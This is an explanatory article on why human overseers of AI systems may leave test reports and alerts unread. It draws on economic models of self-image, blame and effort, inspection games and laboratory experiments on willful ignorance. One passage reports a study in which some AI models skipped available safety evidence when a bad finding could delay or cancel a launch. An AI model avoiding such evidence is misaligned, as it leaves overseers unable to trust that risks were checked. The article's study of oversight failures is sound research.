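# Why human overseers of AI systems may choose not to look

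## What it means for an overseer to choose not to look

Overseers, the people an organisation appoints to check its AI systems, can often learn about a system's faults only by opening a file or ordering a test, and what they find may oblige them to act. For example, a manager at a bank has to approve the release of a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans. On the Friday before a Monday launch, the testing team sends her a report, and she has heard from a colleague that one of the tests went badly. If she opens the report and finds a serious fault, she will have to postpone the launch and explain the delay to people who have waited for it since spring. If she approves the release without opening the report, the launch goes ahead, and if the chatbot later misleads a customer, she can truthfully say that she did not know of the fault.

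An overseer who chooses not to look may be practising willful ignorance, which means avoiding information because knowing it would make a preferred action harder to justify. Some researchers call this deliberate or strategic ignorance. The term applies only if the information is available to her and relevant to her decision, and she avoids it because of what knowing it would require her to do.

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a survey of research in economics and psychology, counts avoidance as "active" only if the person knows that the information exists and either has free access to it or would avoid it even if access were free. A person can know that information exists without knowing what it is, just as a teacher, in the survey's example, can know that the students' ratings have come in without knowing whether they are any good. The bank manager is in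 much the same position, except that there is also a rumour. Information can also be available before anyone has produced it, as a diagnosis is to a patient who only has to take the test.

The condition about motive narrows the term further, because people avoid information for many reasons. Investors look at their portfolios less when the market is down. In one survey of people at high risk of HIV that Golman and colleagues cite, 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result, and 23% of these said they were afraid of it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) draws on earlier reviews to list three things people put off by not knowing: threats to their beliefs, unpleasant emotions and obligations. Willful ignorance, as the term applies to overseers here, concerns the obligations. A manager who leaves the report closed only because she cannot bear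 to see two years of work fail is not willfully ignorant in this sense, because she is not protecting a decision.

A manager who reads the report and then talks herself out of its conclusions is also not willfully ignorant, because she can no longer say that she did not know. Golman and colleagues do treat such biased reading as a form of avoidance, and it may do as much harm as willful ignorance.

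### What reviewers, approvers and monitors leave undone

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when necessary to reduce a risk. It notes that the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm; systemic oversight, which monitors many outputs and leads to redesign or retraining; and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. All three apply to systems already in use, so they do not clearly cover the bank manager, who decides whether to start using a system. Sorting overseers by the decision they face makes it easier to identify who could have looked, and at what.

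A reviewer checks single outputs or actions of an AI system before they take effect. Examples are a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient and a programmer who permits or refuses a command that a coding agent proposes. The reviewer can usually open the relevant information, such as the scan, the full text of the command or the AI's reasons, with a click. For a reviewer, not looking means leaving the explanation unopened. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, put people in the role of a lender, with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI was penalising non-White or female borrowers.

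The approver decides whether an organisation releases a system or puts it to use. She can avoid looking by leaving a result unread or, more thoroughly, by never ordering the test. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on what companies can be said to know, describes a similar hypothetical case. A firm may be processing transactions that sanctions forbid, and a compliance officer could write a simple query to search the logs for them. A senior manager instead tells the compliance team to run no new proactive screens until the next scheduled audit. The instruction sounds routine, but it leaves a record, unlike an approver's failure to mention a test.

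Monitors watch a running system and its alerts, many of which come from automated checkers, software that does the first round of monitoring. A monitor fails to look when she does not follow up an alert. Unlike the manager with the closed file, she already has a piece of bad news, and she avoids finding out its cause and extent. She can less easily claim that she knew nothing, so she will probably use softer methods, such as closing the alert as a probable false alarm or raising the threshold so that fewer come in. Golman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a reader glances at a headline and decides not to read the article. The stakes can be large for monitors who work with aggregate data, since a confirmed decline in a system's accuracy may commit the organisation to retraining it.

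### Telling willful ignorance from its look-alikes

An unopened report does not show why the overseer didn't open it. The most direct way to find out is to change only what the overseer would be obliged to do after reading it, and see whether they now open it.

*Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) measured how much people avoid information to protect their image, in their own eyes or other people's. Its six studies, run in the laboratory and online, used the hidden-information game, in which a person chooses between two options and can first reveal, for free, how each affects someone else's payoff. In the ordinary version, one option always pays the chooser more, so not knowing its effect on the other person gives them an excuse to take it. In the control version, that money went to another participant, so the chooser had no selfish decision to excuse. The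 screens, the information and the possible conflict between two people's payoffs stayed the same. Across the studies, 62–73% of people skipped the information in the ordinary version and 41–56% skipped it in the control. By this measure, image concerns accounted for only 14–34% of the skipping.

Exley and Kessler warn against relying on the exact percentages, and their participants had only cents to a few dollars at stake, far less than a career. Still, most of the avoidance in their experiment would have happened even if participants had no need for an excuse. When all we know is that a report went unread, a more ordinary explanation than willful ignorance is probably the better first guess.

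A similar test for the bank manager would be to send her a report of the same length, on an equally busy Friday, about a product that somebody else has to approve. If she reads that one and leaves her own closed, the obligation is probably the reason. Waiting to see whether she reads her own report after the launch is a weaker test, because by then both the obligation and the deadline have gone.

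One reason an overseer may not look is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking because one trusts the machine. A reviewer with this bias expects to find nothing wrong and doesn't mind if a colleague looks instead. Weakening that trust should get the reviewer to check. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by an Arizona State University researcher in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically than when encouraged to accept them automatically. By contrast, telling a willfully ignorant reviewer that the machine often errs might well make her less willing to check, because she would be more likely to find a fault she doesn't want to know about.

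Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests. An organisation can tell it apart from a choice not to look by using planted faults, which are known errors inserted into a reviewer's work. A tired reviewer catches more of them at nine in the morning than at four in the afternoon, and recovers after a break. A reviewer who avoids looking in order to keep an excuse would miss the expensive ones even at nine. Approval rates alone do not help here. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that when reviewers pass most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the reviewers may be approving its work without checking it.

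An overloaded overseer has more cases than time to review them, so a shorter queue should fix the problem. What goes unread also helps distinguish overload from avoidance. Overloaded people tend to drop whatever is long or arrives late, while someone avoiding an obligation drops whatever could stop the launch, even if it is only two pages. But Golman and colleagues observe that people may use the cost of a medical test to justify, to themselves or others, skipping it for other reasons. An overseer can use a full calendar the same way, and nobody will find out until the overseer has time and still doesn't read the report.

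Some overseers could not do the job even if they wanted to. Kasneci and Kasneci use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment, perhaps for lack of time, expertise, evidence or authority. One can test for missing skill by giving the reviewer an already open file that contains a known fault, and for missing authority by giving them the power to stop the release. A reviewer who had not looked because looking was pointless should then start, but one who wanted to keep an excuse has, if anything, a stronger reason not to look, because the power to stop a release tends to bring a duty to use it.

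An overseer may also decide, sensibly, that checking is not worth the time. A monitor who receives two hundred minor alerts a day and samples ten of them may be doing what her employer should want. Economists call this rational inattention, and Golman and colleagues exclude it from active avoidance because attention takes effort. An employer can test for it by removing the effort, for instance by printing the main finding in one line on the approval form. A monitor who was only saving effort will read the line, but someone who would give something up to avoid seeing it has another motive. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 5% of participants gave up $10 rather than learn whether they had one type of herpes virus, and 16% did so for the type that most of them considered more serious. Dread is a likelier motive there than avoiding an obligation, but the test would work for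 either.

People also underestimate how useful a check is. In a second experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. A reviewer who makes this mistake leaves useful explanations unopened even though she has no motive to avoid what they show. Showing her how much they improve her decisions ought to change her behaviour.

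These causes can occur together in one person, but they are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Training helps with misplaced trust and missing skill, and lighter workloads help with fatigue and overload. A better form may help with inattention. In a version of Exley and Kessler's game where the chooser received no money and the other players' interests didn't conflict, 45% skipped the information when they could go straight to the payoffs, compared with 20% when they first had to state whether they wanted to see it. None of these remedies changes what the bank manager faces if she reads the report on Friday, and training may even make her more aware of what reading it would commit her to. But an employer who treats every missed fault as evasion will punish tired people and leave the queue as long as it was.

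### Ignorance that improves a decision

Some ways of not looking improve judgment. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) collects examples. Orchestras that had musicians audition behind a screen raised the proportion of women they hired. Scientific journals hide authors' and reviewers' names from each other, and American courts generally keep a defendant's criminal record out of the trial that decides guilt.

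Blinding can also make a second check more independent. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that a hospital computer system could hide the first reader's diagnosis from the second reader of an X-ray, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake. In an experiment they cite, people who saw an adviser's numerical estimate before making their own drifted towards it. They then saw that the two estimates agreed and felt more confident in the adviser than people who had made their own estimate first. A reviewer therefore has good reason to avoid seeing the AI's recommendation until they have formed their own view of the case.

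Such cases differ from the unread report mostly in motive, and the motive shows in how people arrange them. An orchestra can announce its screen in advance and defend it to the candidates. The X-ray reader's ignorance is temporary, and somebody compares the two diagnoses afterwards. The bank manager could hardly announce a policy of not reading test reports in the week before a launch. Hertwig and colleagues caution that turning a blind eye can perpetuate injustice, and mention child-abuse cases in sport and education in which many people in authority seem to have willfully ignored troubling information.

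Blinding also fails when bias enters by another route. Hertwig and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm for choosing patients for extra care. Its designers had withheld race from it, yet it gave Black patients lower risk scores than comparably ill White patients. It used past health care spending as a stand-in for illness, and hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients. A lender who leaves the AI's explanation closed might say that she is keeping race and sex out of her own judgment. But in Chan's experiment, the AI had already marked borrowers down on those grounds, and leaving the explanation closed only kept the lender from finding out.

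## Theories of why not knowing can pay

On the simplest economic account, reading a free report cannot hurt an overseer, because she can always ignore it. Economists have used three kinds of model to explain why she might still leave it unread. Not looking protects her opinion of herself in the first kind, protects her from other people's blame in the second, and saves her effort in the third. They have different implications for what would get her to look.

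### Protecting one's opinion of oneself

Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, assume that people are unsure how much they care about others and judge it from their own choices. They model one person as two selves. The first knows her preferences and makes the decision, while the second sees only what the first knew and did, and draws conclusions from that, as a person might years later when she has forgotten her motives. The published version, *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), describes willful ignorance as an excuse that makes those conclusions less clear.

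For the bank manager, the good deed is postponing the launch of a faulty chatbot. Let G be what Monday's launch is worth to her, c the cost of reading the report, and W the harm that postponing would spare customers. W equals w if there is a serious fault, which has probability q, and zero otherwise. In this notation, her utility is

u = a(θW − G) − cI + μE[θ | σ, a]

Here a is 1 if she postpones and 0 if she launches, and I is 1 if she reads the report. Her concern for customers is θ, which runs from 0 to 1. The last term is her self-image. E[θ | σ, a] is the concern her observing self infers from what she learned (σ) and what she did (a), and μ is how much she cares about that inference. Grossman and van der Weele assume that μ is smaller than G, so that nobody postpones for self-image alone. They also assume that some people are purely selfish, with θ and μ both at zero.

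If a fault is likely enough and reading the report takes little effort, the model has an equilibrium with a cut-off. People with θ above the cut-off read the report and postpone the launch if they find a fault, while people below it launch without reading. Anyone who launches despite a known fault looks purely selfish, the worst possible image in the model.

Some people just below the cut-off would postpone if they knew of a fault, but prefer not to know. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that G is 10, w is 12.5 and μ is 8, that reading is free, and that q is 0.8 because of the rumour about the failed test. Suppose too that θ is spread evenly over the population, with hardly anyone purely selfish. The cut-off is then 0.4, so the average θ is 0.7 among readers and 0.2 among non-readers. The manager's image is therefore worth 5.6 if she reads the report and acts on what she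 finds, and 1.6 if she leaves it closed.

Suppose the manager's own θ is 0.36. If she reads about a fault, postponing gives her 4.5 − 10 + 5.6, or 0.1, and launching gives her 0, so she postpones. If the report is clean, she launches and gets the full 5.6. On average, reading gives her 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5.6, or 1.2. That is less than the 1.6 she gets by leaving the report closed, so she doesn't read it, and she would give up as much as 0.4 to keep it closed. Sparing the customers is worth only 4.5 to her, and she loses 10 by postponing, so if she knew of a fault, she would postpone only because she dreads looking selfish to herself. She escapes that pressure by not reading, and she can still truthfully tell herself that she would have postponed if she had known.

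Not looking can give an overseer an excuse without her having to fool herself. Her observing self knows that she chose not to look and thinks less of her for it, but it cannot tell her apart from others who don't look, some of whom care a fair amount. This answers the objection that an excuse should be worthless to someone who knows she arranged it.

The model also has an equilibrium in which nobody with a conscience stays ignorant when looking takes little effort, because everyone thinks it is worse to launch without reading the report than to launch knowing about the fault. Grossman and van der Weele leave the question of which equilibrium people play to experiments. For an organisation, the choice between the two amounts to a norm about what sort of person leaves a report unread, and the model doesn't cover where such a norm comes from.

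Optional information can also produce more selfish choices than information nobody can avoid. When everyone knows about the fault, only selfish people launch, and moderately concerned people postpone to set themselves apart. When reading is optional and free, some selfish people read out of curiosity. Reading is then weaker evidence of a conscience, so some moderately concerned people choose not to read. This result holds only if people care a good deal about their image and the purely selfish are neither too few nor too many.

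### Avoiding blame

The observer in this model could equally be another person. Grossman and van der Weele note, though, that outside observers often can't see what a person knew, and that prosecutors in the Watergate and Enron trials had to establish who knew what and when. Enron's top executives argued that their ignorance of any fraud should clear them, although they had told the company's lawyers not to inquire into its accounting. Executives like these may not have cared about their self-image, so a model of blame can leave it out.

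The following example is an illustration and does not come from a study. Launching is worth G to an approver, a fault exists with probability q, and reading the report costs her c. If she finds a fault, she stops the launch. If she doesn't look and there is a fault, she faces an expected penalty B for a fault she did not look for. Reading pays (1 − q)G − c, because she launches only when there is no fault. Not reading pays G − qB. She therefore reads only if

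B ≥ G + c/q

With G = 10, c = 1 and q = 0.2, the penalty has to be at least 15. If the AI improves until q is 0.01, the minimum penalty rises to 110.

The threshold includes G because the approver loses a launch for each fault she finds. The c/q term is the average effort she puts into reading per fault found. On average she reads five reports to find one fault when q is 0.2, and a hundred when q is 0.01. Only G reflects willful ignorance. An approver who faces a penalty of 8 will leave the report closed even if reading it takes no effort, because she is better off not knowing. G makes up 10 of the threshold's 15 when q is 0.2, but only 10 of its 110 when q is 0.01. So the better the system, the weaker an unread report is as evidence that the approver had something to avoid.

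B is also an average over everything that may happen after a fault gets out. If investigators trace only one fault in ten back to the approver, the penalty in that one case has to be 150 when q is 0.2 and 1,100 when q is 0.01. Observers may also be lenient with her. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of experiments, cites evidence that ignorance can still protect people from blame, which would keep B low.

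The law can raise B through constructive knowledge, the rule that treats people as knowing what they should have found out, but penalizing those who didn't look the same as those who knew may not be enough to make them look. A penalty of 12 for launching with a known fault would stop an approver who knows, since the launch is worth only 10 to her. If the same penalty applied to an approver who never looked, she would read a free report. But if the report cost her 1 and q was 0.2, she would not read it, because B would have to exceed 15.

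An employer also should not always want the penalty above the threshold. If a released fault does harm H, and stopping a launch causes a combined loss of G to everyone, then reading is worthwhile overall only if H is at least G + c/q. With q at 0.01 and H at 50, an approver who faced a penalty of 110 would read about a hundred reports and stop a launch, a total loss of 110, to prevent harm of 50.

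Blame can also keep a report from being written. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress records of dangers unless rules require documentation and outsiders scrutinise it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points to cyber insurance, where policyholders and insurers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers and bury forensic findings that could be evidence of negligence. In the example, a written finding moves a firm from the penalty for not looking to the higher penalty for knowing.

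*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* tested AI models, not people, and separated the effect of a duty to fix problems from the effect of possibly losing the launch. All four models always looked at the safety evidence when doing so was free and created no obligation. When a bad finding would create a duty to fix the problem and might also delay or cancel the launch, OpenAI's o3 looked in 40% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in 90%, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still always looked. When the duty remained but cancellation was no longer a threat, o3 looked in 86% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 96%. The possible loss of the launch, G in the example, therefore seems to have deterred them more than the duty did. The cost of retrieving the evidence also had a larger effect than the obligation. Human approvers may weigh these things differently, partly because their careers are at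 stake.

### Saving effort

Even an overseer who has nothing to gain from a launch and nothing to fear from a fault may not look, because looking takes effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school have formalised what they call the human-AI contracting paradox: the rarer an AI's errors become, the more it costs to pay people to catch them.

The reason is the same ratio c/q as before, the cost of checking divided by the chance that the AI is wrong. Suppose an employer rewards a reviewer for each output that turns out to be correct, and checking an output costs her 1 and catches any error. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking raises her chance of the reward by 0.2, so the reward must be at least 5 to cover her cost. If the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, the reward must be at least 100. The employer then pays that 100 on almost every output, since almost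 all of them would have been right without her. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of the research, lists what a rational employer may do instead: limit or delay the AI's adoption, do without the reviewer and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

A more sophisticated bonus scheme does not solve the problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/q. They also prove that the payment may grow more slowly under other schemes that depend only on which outputs were correct, but it must still rise without limit as q approaches zero. These schemes include random spot checks, bonuses for overall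 accuracy and comparisons with other reviewers. The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. A large enough fine for each missed error would motivate a reviewer, and the employer would rarely have to collect it, but few employees could pay a fine many times the value of their work.

Yin and colleagues' solution is for the employer to make the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and pay a bonus only when the reviewer corrects one of these planted faults. If one output in ten contains a planted fault and the bonus is 10, checking earns the reviewer 1 on average, which covers her cost however good the AI is. The employer also pays 1 on average. In their more general model, where effort can range from none to full, the reviewer's best effort depends on the share of planted faults and the size of the bonus, but not on the AI's accuracy.

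The scheme works only if reviewers can't spot a planted fault without checking for it. Yin and colleagues suggest slightly altering genuine outputs or reusing past AI mistakes that people have corrected. They tested the scheme on existing survey and protein data and assumed a formula for how effort responds to pay, so their results show what it would save if people behave as modeled.

Planted faults should also get someone who would rather not know to read, but the bonus has to be larger. Suppose the approver from the blame example faces no penalty for missing a fault, and a tenth of her files contain planted faults. She can't look for the planted faults without also finding the real ones, and she loses a launch for each real one she finds. The bonus needed to get her to read is 28 when q is 0.2 and about 11 when q is 0.01. For a reviewer with no stake in the launch, it is 10 in both cases.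 The difference nearly disappears as real faults become rare, because reading then seldom threatens a launch.

Effort models also imply that checking can stop suddenly. In a model by Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), workers choose whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to verify the result, and an arbitrarily small difference in their ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, finds a similar sudden change in academic peer review, where reviewers are unpaid and gain mainly from appearing to do the job. Once AI can write a plausible enough review, people who used to decline invitations accept them and submit the AI's text, so the journal gets more reviewers but a smaller share of them read the paper. The same could happen to reviewers of AI systems if they produce only a written comment.

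These calculations all assume that the overseer knows q, but someone who seldom checks has little chance to learn it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, because their verification is biased and they explore too little. An overseer who wrongly believes that faults are rare may therefore skip the checks that would correct that belief.

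### When the fault rate depends on the checking

A development team's choices can also affect the number of faults. If the team expects nobody to read its test reports, it may test less. Game theorists study such situations with the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard inspection game. Someone who breaks the rule gains from it but faces a larger penalty if caught. Inspecting has a cost, which is smaller than the reward for catching a violation. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If inspectors always inspect, nobody breaks the rule, so inspectors have no reason to keep inspecting. If they then stop, people can again gain by breaking the rule. In equilibrium, both sides act at random, each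 at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. The violation rate equals the cost of inspecting divided by the reward for a catch, and the inspection rate equals the gain from a violation divided by the penalty.

Suppose that a team gains 2 by skipping its tests and loses 10 if caught, and that an inspector loses 1 by looking and gains 5 for a catch. The team skips its tests 20% of the time, and the inspector looks 20% of the time. If the penalty doubles to 20, the inspector looks only 10% of the time, but the team still skips its tests 20% of the time because the heavier penalty and the rarer inspections cancel out. Raising the inspector's reward from 5 to 10 does reduce the skipping, to 10%. On this model, an organisation that wants fewer faults should therefore look first at what its overseers gain from finding one.

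Overseers may well lose from challenging good work. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the game to two AI models, one that answers questions and one that audits the answers, and add a penalty for the auditor when it challenges a sound answer. By their formula, if the auditor loses 1 point for each audit and gains 5 for each bad answer it catches, a 3-point penalty for each sound answer challenged raises the equilibrium rate of bad answers from 20% to 50%. Human overseers who hear complaints whenever they delay a good product are in a similar position.

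The finding that penalties don't matter depends on the equilibrium holding. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated limited numbers of people who copy whoever is doing better, and the system drifted until everyone on one side behaved the same way. Heavy penalties then suppressed violations, as did light penalties only slightly larger than the gain, while penalties in between worked least well. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the penalty again stopped mattering, and violations that began below the equilibrium rate became universal. Overseers of AI are often scarce compared with the outputs they check, but an AI system already in use doesn't necessarily change its behaviour when inspections become rarer. Where it doesn't, q is fixed and the overseer again faces the plain effort problem.

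### Where the predictions differ

If effort is the only reason people avoid information, they should stop avoiding it when it is free. If the approver is avoiding blame, they still won't look unless the penalty for not looking is at least as large as the value of the launch. Under the self-image model, some people would even pay to stay ignorant, and a minority in one of Grossman and van der Weele's experiments did. However, even free information takes a moment's attention, and Grossman and Hua think inattention and limited memory may explain a sizable portion of the ignorance in experiments.

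The self-image and blame theories make different predictions when looking is private. If nobody else can find out whether the manager opened the file, its contents can still hurt her opinion of herself, so the self-image model predicts that she will keep avoiding it. A manager who fears only blame has no reason to avoid it, because she can open it, launch anyway and say that she never saw it. Privacy changes little in the effort models, which already assume that the employer can't see effort. A log of who opened which file should therefore affect people differently. It lets an employer pay people directly for reading, which helps when the problem is lack of effort. But it also makes each opened file proof of knowledge, which may deter people who fear blame from looking unless the employer also blames them for the files they leave unopened.

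Rarer faults should reduce looking in the effort models, since c/q rises. In the blame example they reduce it only if reading takes effort, because the threshold stays at G when c is zero. In the self-image model, rarer faults should increase looking when it takes little or no effort, because someone who reads will probably find nothing and can think well of herself without giving up anything. In the bank manager's example, the share of people who leave the report closed falls from 44% to 37% as q drops from 0.9 to 0.75, and below about 0.73 this kind of equilibrium no longer exists. This fits badly with Grossman and Hua's finding that people see staying ignorant as less wrong when a selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone, which should make them look less.

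## Laboratory experiments on avoiding information about harm to others

Most experiments on willful ignorance use some version of the hidden-information game, which Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang introduced in 2007. Its advantage is that the experimenters also know how similar people behave when given the information from the start.

### The game and its comparison group

The game pairs strangers anonymously. One of them, the chooser, picks between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. The other person makes no decision. In half of the games, A gives the other person $1 and B gives them $5, so the two people's interests conflict. In the other half, A gives the other person $5 and B gives them $1, so their interests align.

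The chooser knows all this, but not which kind of game she is in. Her screen shows her own payoffs, with question marks in place of the other person's. She can click a button to reveal the missing numbers, or pick A or B without looking. Clicking is free, and the other person never learns whether she clicked.

A comparison group played only the conflicting game, with all payoffs visible from the start. In that group, 74% of choosers took B, giving up $1 so that a stranger would get $4 more. In the hidden version, a chooser who wants the stranger to have the $5 has to click the button to find out which option gives it. If the two groups had the same mix of people, only about 26% of the hidden-information group should have had no reason to click, but 44% didn't click, according to Grossman and Hua. Among choosers in the hidden-information group who faced the conflicting game, only 37% picked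 B, half the share in the comparison group.

Dana and his co-authors said these choosers were using "moral wiggle room", uncertainty about consequences that lets a person act selfishly without seeming selfish. They argued that much of the generosity in the comparison group came from people who felt compelled to give and didn't much value the result.

Clicking a button to reveal the payoffs, however, takes a little effort and delays the payout. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one labelled to reveal the other person's payoffs and one labelled not to. Choosers had to open one of them, so looking and not looking took the same effort. They collected their pay from envelopes so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had done what. Still, 53% opened the folder that kept the payoffs hidden. The experiment had only 27 choosers,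 so the exact figure means little, but the effort of clicking is evidently not the only reason people avoid looking. When the experimenters asked the recipients what might motivate a chooser to do this, one suggested a wish "to remain blind to what they are doing to the other person".

### How often people stay ignorant

Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of the game. When participants could avoid the information, 40% did, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received it automatically. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers, Linh Vu and Margarita Leib, gives the two rates of altruistic choice as 55% with full information and 39% when people could avoid it.

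Grossman and Hua calculated ignorance rates for 14 of the published articles in Vu and colleagues' meta-analysis. Of 3,332 participants, 1,492 (45%) stayed ignorant, and the median study had a rate of 44%, the same as in the original experiment. Because the meta-analysis already included these articles, the figures don't independently confirm its result. The range of rates, from 16% to 73%, is more informative. In 11 of the 14, more than a third of participants stayed ignorant.

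Some of this variation has known causes. People avoid more information under time pressure and less when it is cheaper to get, and screen layout also has a large effect. Other results remain unexplained. Grossman and Hua list null effects in Norwegian samples, in some donation experiments and in games that depend on trust. Neither labels that mentioned corruption nor cues meant to arouse empathy changed how many people looked. Researchers have also found in pilot studies that small changes in the wording of the question can have large effects. Because the results vary so much, neither 40% nor 45% is a reliable estimate of how many overseers would leave a report closed.

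The basic pattern extends beyond American students. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, an experiment with 7,978 participants, reports willful ignorance across countries. *Reluctant altruism* (Vu and Molho, 2025) found that altruistic choices were on average 20 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information, and that the drop was larger among people more prone to guilt than to shame. Vu and Molho interpret this as a sign that people are escaping guilt. But guilt-prone people also gave more when they had full information, so their giving had more room to drop, and the same pattern could appear if some of them had overlooked the button that reveals the information.

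### Whether people mean to stay ignorant

Vu and colleagues tested whether people had a motive for avoiding the information by comparing those who clicked the button to get it with those who received it without asking. Those who clicked were seven percentage points more likely to choose the altruistic option. If people had missed the button at random, the two groups would have behaved alike, so the people who didn't click must have been less generous on average.

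Vu and Leib acknowledge that some people may have failed to click by accident. But they argue that if confusion, laziness or indifference alone caused ignorance, the comparison would have shown no real difference. This argument holds for confusion, but indifference alone could produce a difference. Someone who will take the $6 whatever happens to the other person has no reason to click and doesn't need ignorance as an excuse.

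Indifference alone can't explain the results, because selfish people who skip useless information would have taken the $6 anyway, and the overall share of altruistic choices would have stayed at 55%. Indifference combined with inattention could explain them. Suppose that 55 people in every 100 are generous once they know how their choice affects the other person, and 45 are not. Of 100 people who could look, 60 did, and according to Vu and Leib 36% of those kept the larger payment at the other person's expense. That makes about 38 generous people and 22 selfish ones who looked, so about 17 of the 55 generous people and 23 of the 45 selfish ones did not. These numbers could arise without anyone wanting an excuse, if roughly three in ten people of either sort missed the button and another two in ten of the selfish people saw it but had no use for it. The 17 generous people who didn't look may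 well have wanted an excuse, but we can't tell from the pooled figures.

Exley and Kessler separated the two with a control condition, described earlier, in which the chooser's money went to a third person. This removed any need for an excuse, yet most of the skipping remained. Their six studies had 6,421 participants. Earlier researchers had often measured excuse-seeking by subtracting the share who were selfish under full information from the share who stayed ignorant. Exley and Kessler point out that this method counts a generous person who missed the button and then took the $6 as someone who wanted an excuse. It also leaves out selfish people who avoided the information to feel better about a choice they would have made anyway. In the five studies where they could use it, image concerns accounted for 40–56% of the avoidance by this method, about twice the share they found with their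 control condition.

Exley and Kessler added a version in which the chooser received both payments, her own and the one that would have gone to the other person. They did this because people with no money of their own at stake might be less attentive, which would inflate skipping in the control condition and make image concerns look less important than they are. The payments were small, 10 to 60 cents each. A chooser who picked A without looking would get 90 cents on average, while one who looked first and took the better option would get $1.05. Looking took one click and was worth an extra 15 cents, but 55% still didn't look, compared with 65% in the ordinary version of the same study.

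That is strong evidence for inattention, confusion or laziness, since none of these people could have been protecting their image. However, participants did read the payoffs they were shown, even though many didn't look for the missing ones. In the versions of the experiment where all the payoffs were on the screen and one option was better for both people, 97% picked it. Some may also have disliked having to favour one person over another, or feared bad news. When Exley and Kessler changed the payoffs so that neither problem could arise, avoidance in the control condition fell by 7 to 12 percentage points.

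Exley and Kessler's results still leave a real role for willful ignorance. Removing the need for an excuse reduced skipping in all six studies, and the effect persisted when the stakes were raised tenfold, to $5 or $6. Vu and Molho, who review both sides of the evidence, argue that inattention cannot be the only cause, and Exley and Kessler would agree. The dispute is over how much skipping is due to inattention and how much to willful ignorance, and the control condition is better evidence on this than the comparison between people who asked for the information and people who didn't.

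### Paying not to know

If people leave a button unpressed out of laziness, they should not pay to avoid pressing it, and it should not matter to them when they get the chance to press it. Grossman and van der Weele varied the timing. In the ordinary version of their experiment, 54% of choosers stayed ignorant. In another version, choosers first entered a decision for each of the two possible games, and the computer carried out the one that applied. They could still click to see which game it was, although this could no longer change their decision, and only 26% stayed ignorant.

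A lazy person has even less reason to make a useless click than a useful one, so laziness predicts the opposite result. The self-image theory predicts the result correctly, because choosers who had already said what they would do in the conflicting game could no longer use ignorance as an excuse, and so could look out of curiosity. But the change may instead have occurred because entering a decision for each game made people study the payoffs more closely, so that they were less likely to overlook the button. The groups were small, with 39 choosers in the ordinary version.

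In their other experiment, choosers could earn up to €10 and had to click either to reveal the payoffs or not to reveal them, so nobody could stay ignorant by overlooking a button. Some gave up €0.50 to stay ignorant.

Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019), in *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, measured this willingness to pay on a larger scale, with more than 1,500 participants. In their game, a person can take $2.50 or give it up for a sealed envelope. The envelope has an even chance of being empty or containing a $10 donation to the Malaria Consortium, which fights malaria in sub-Saharan Africa. The person can open the envelope before choosing. Each participant decided whether to open it at nine different prices, from paying $2 to receiving $2.

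Participants in an American online sample were willing to pay an average of 40 cents to keep the envelope closed. When the $10 would go to the participants themselves, people from the same pool were willing to pay an average of 83 cents to open it. So they generally understood what the information was worth, but valued it differently when it could oblige them to give money away. Those who paid to keep the envelope closed didn't finish the study any sooner, which counts against the idea that they were paying to save time.

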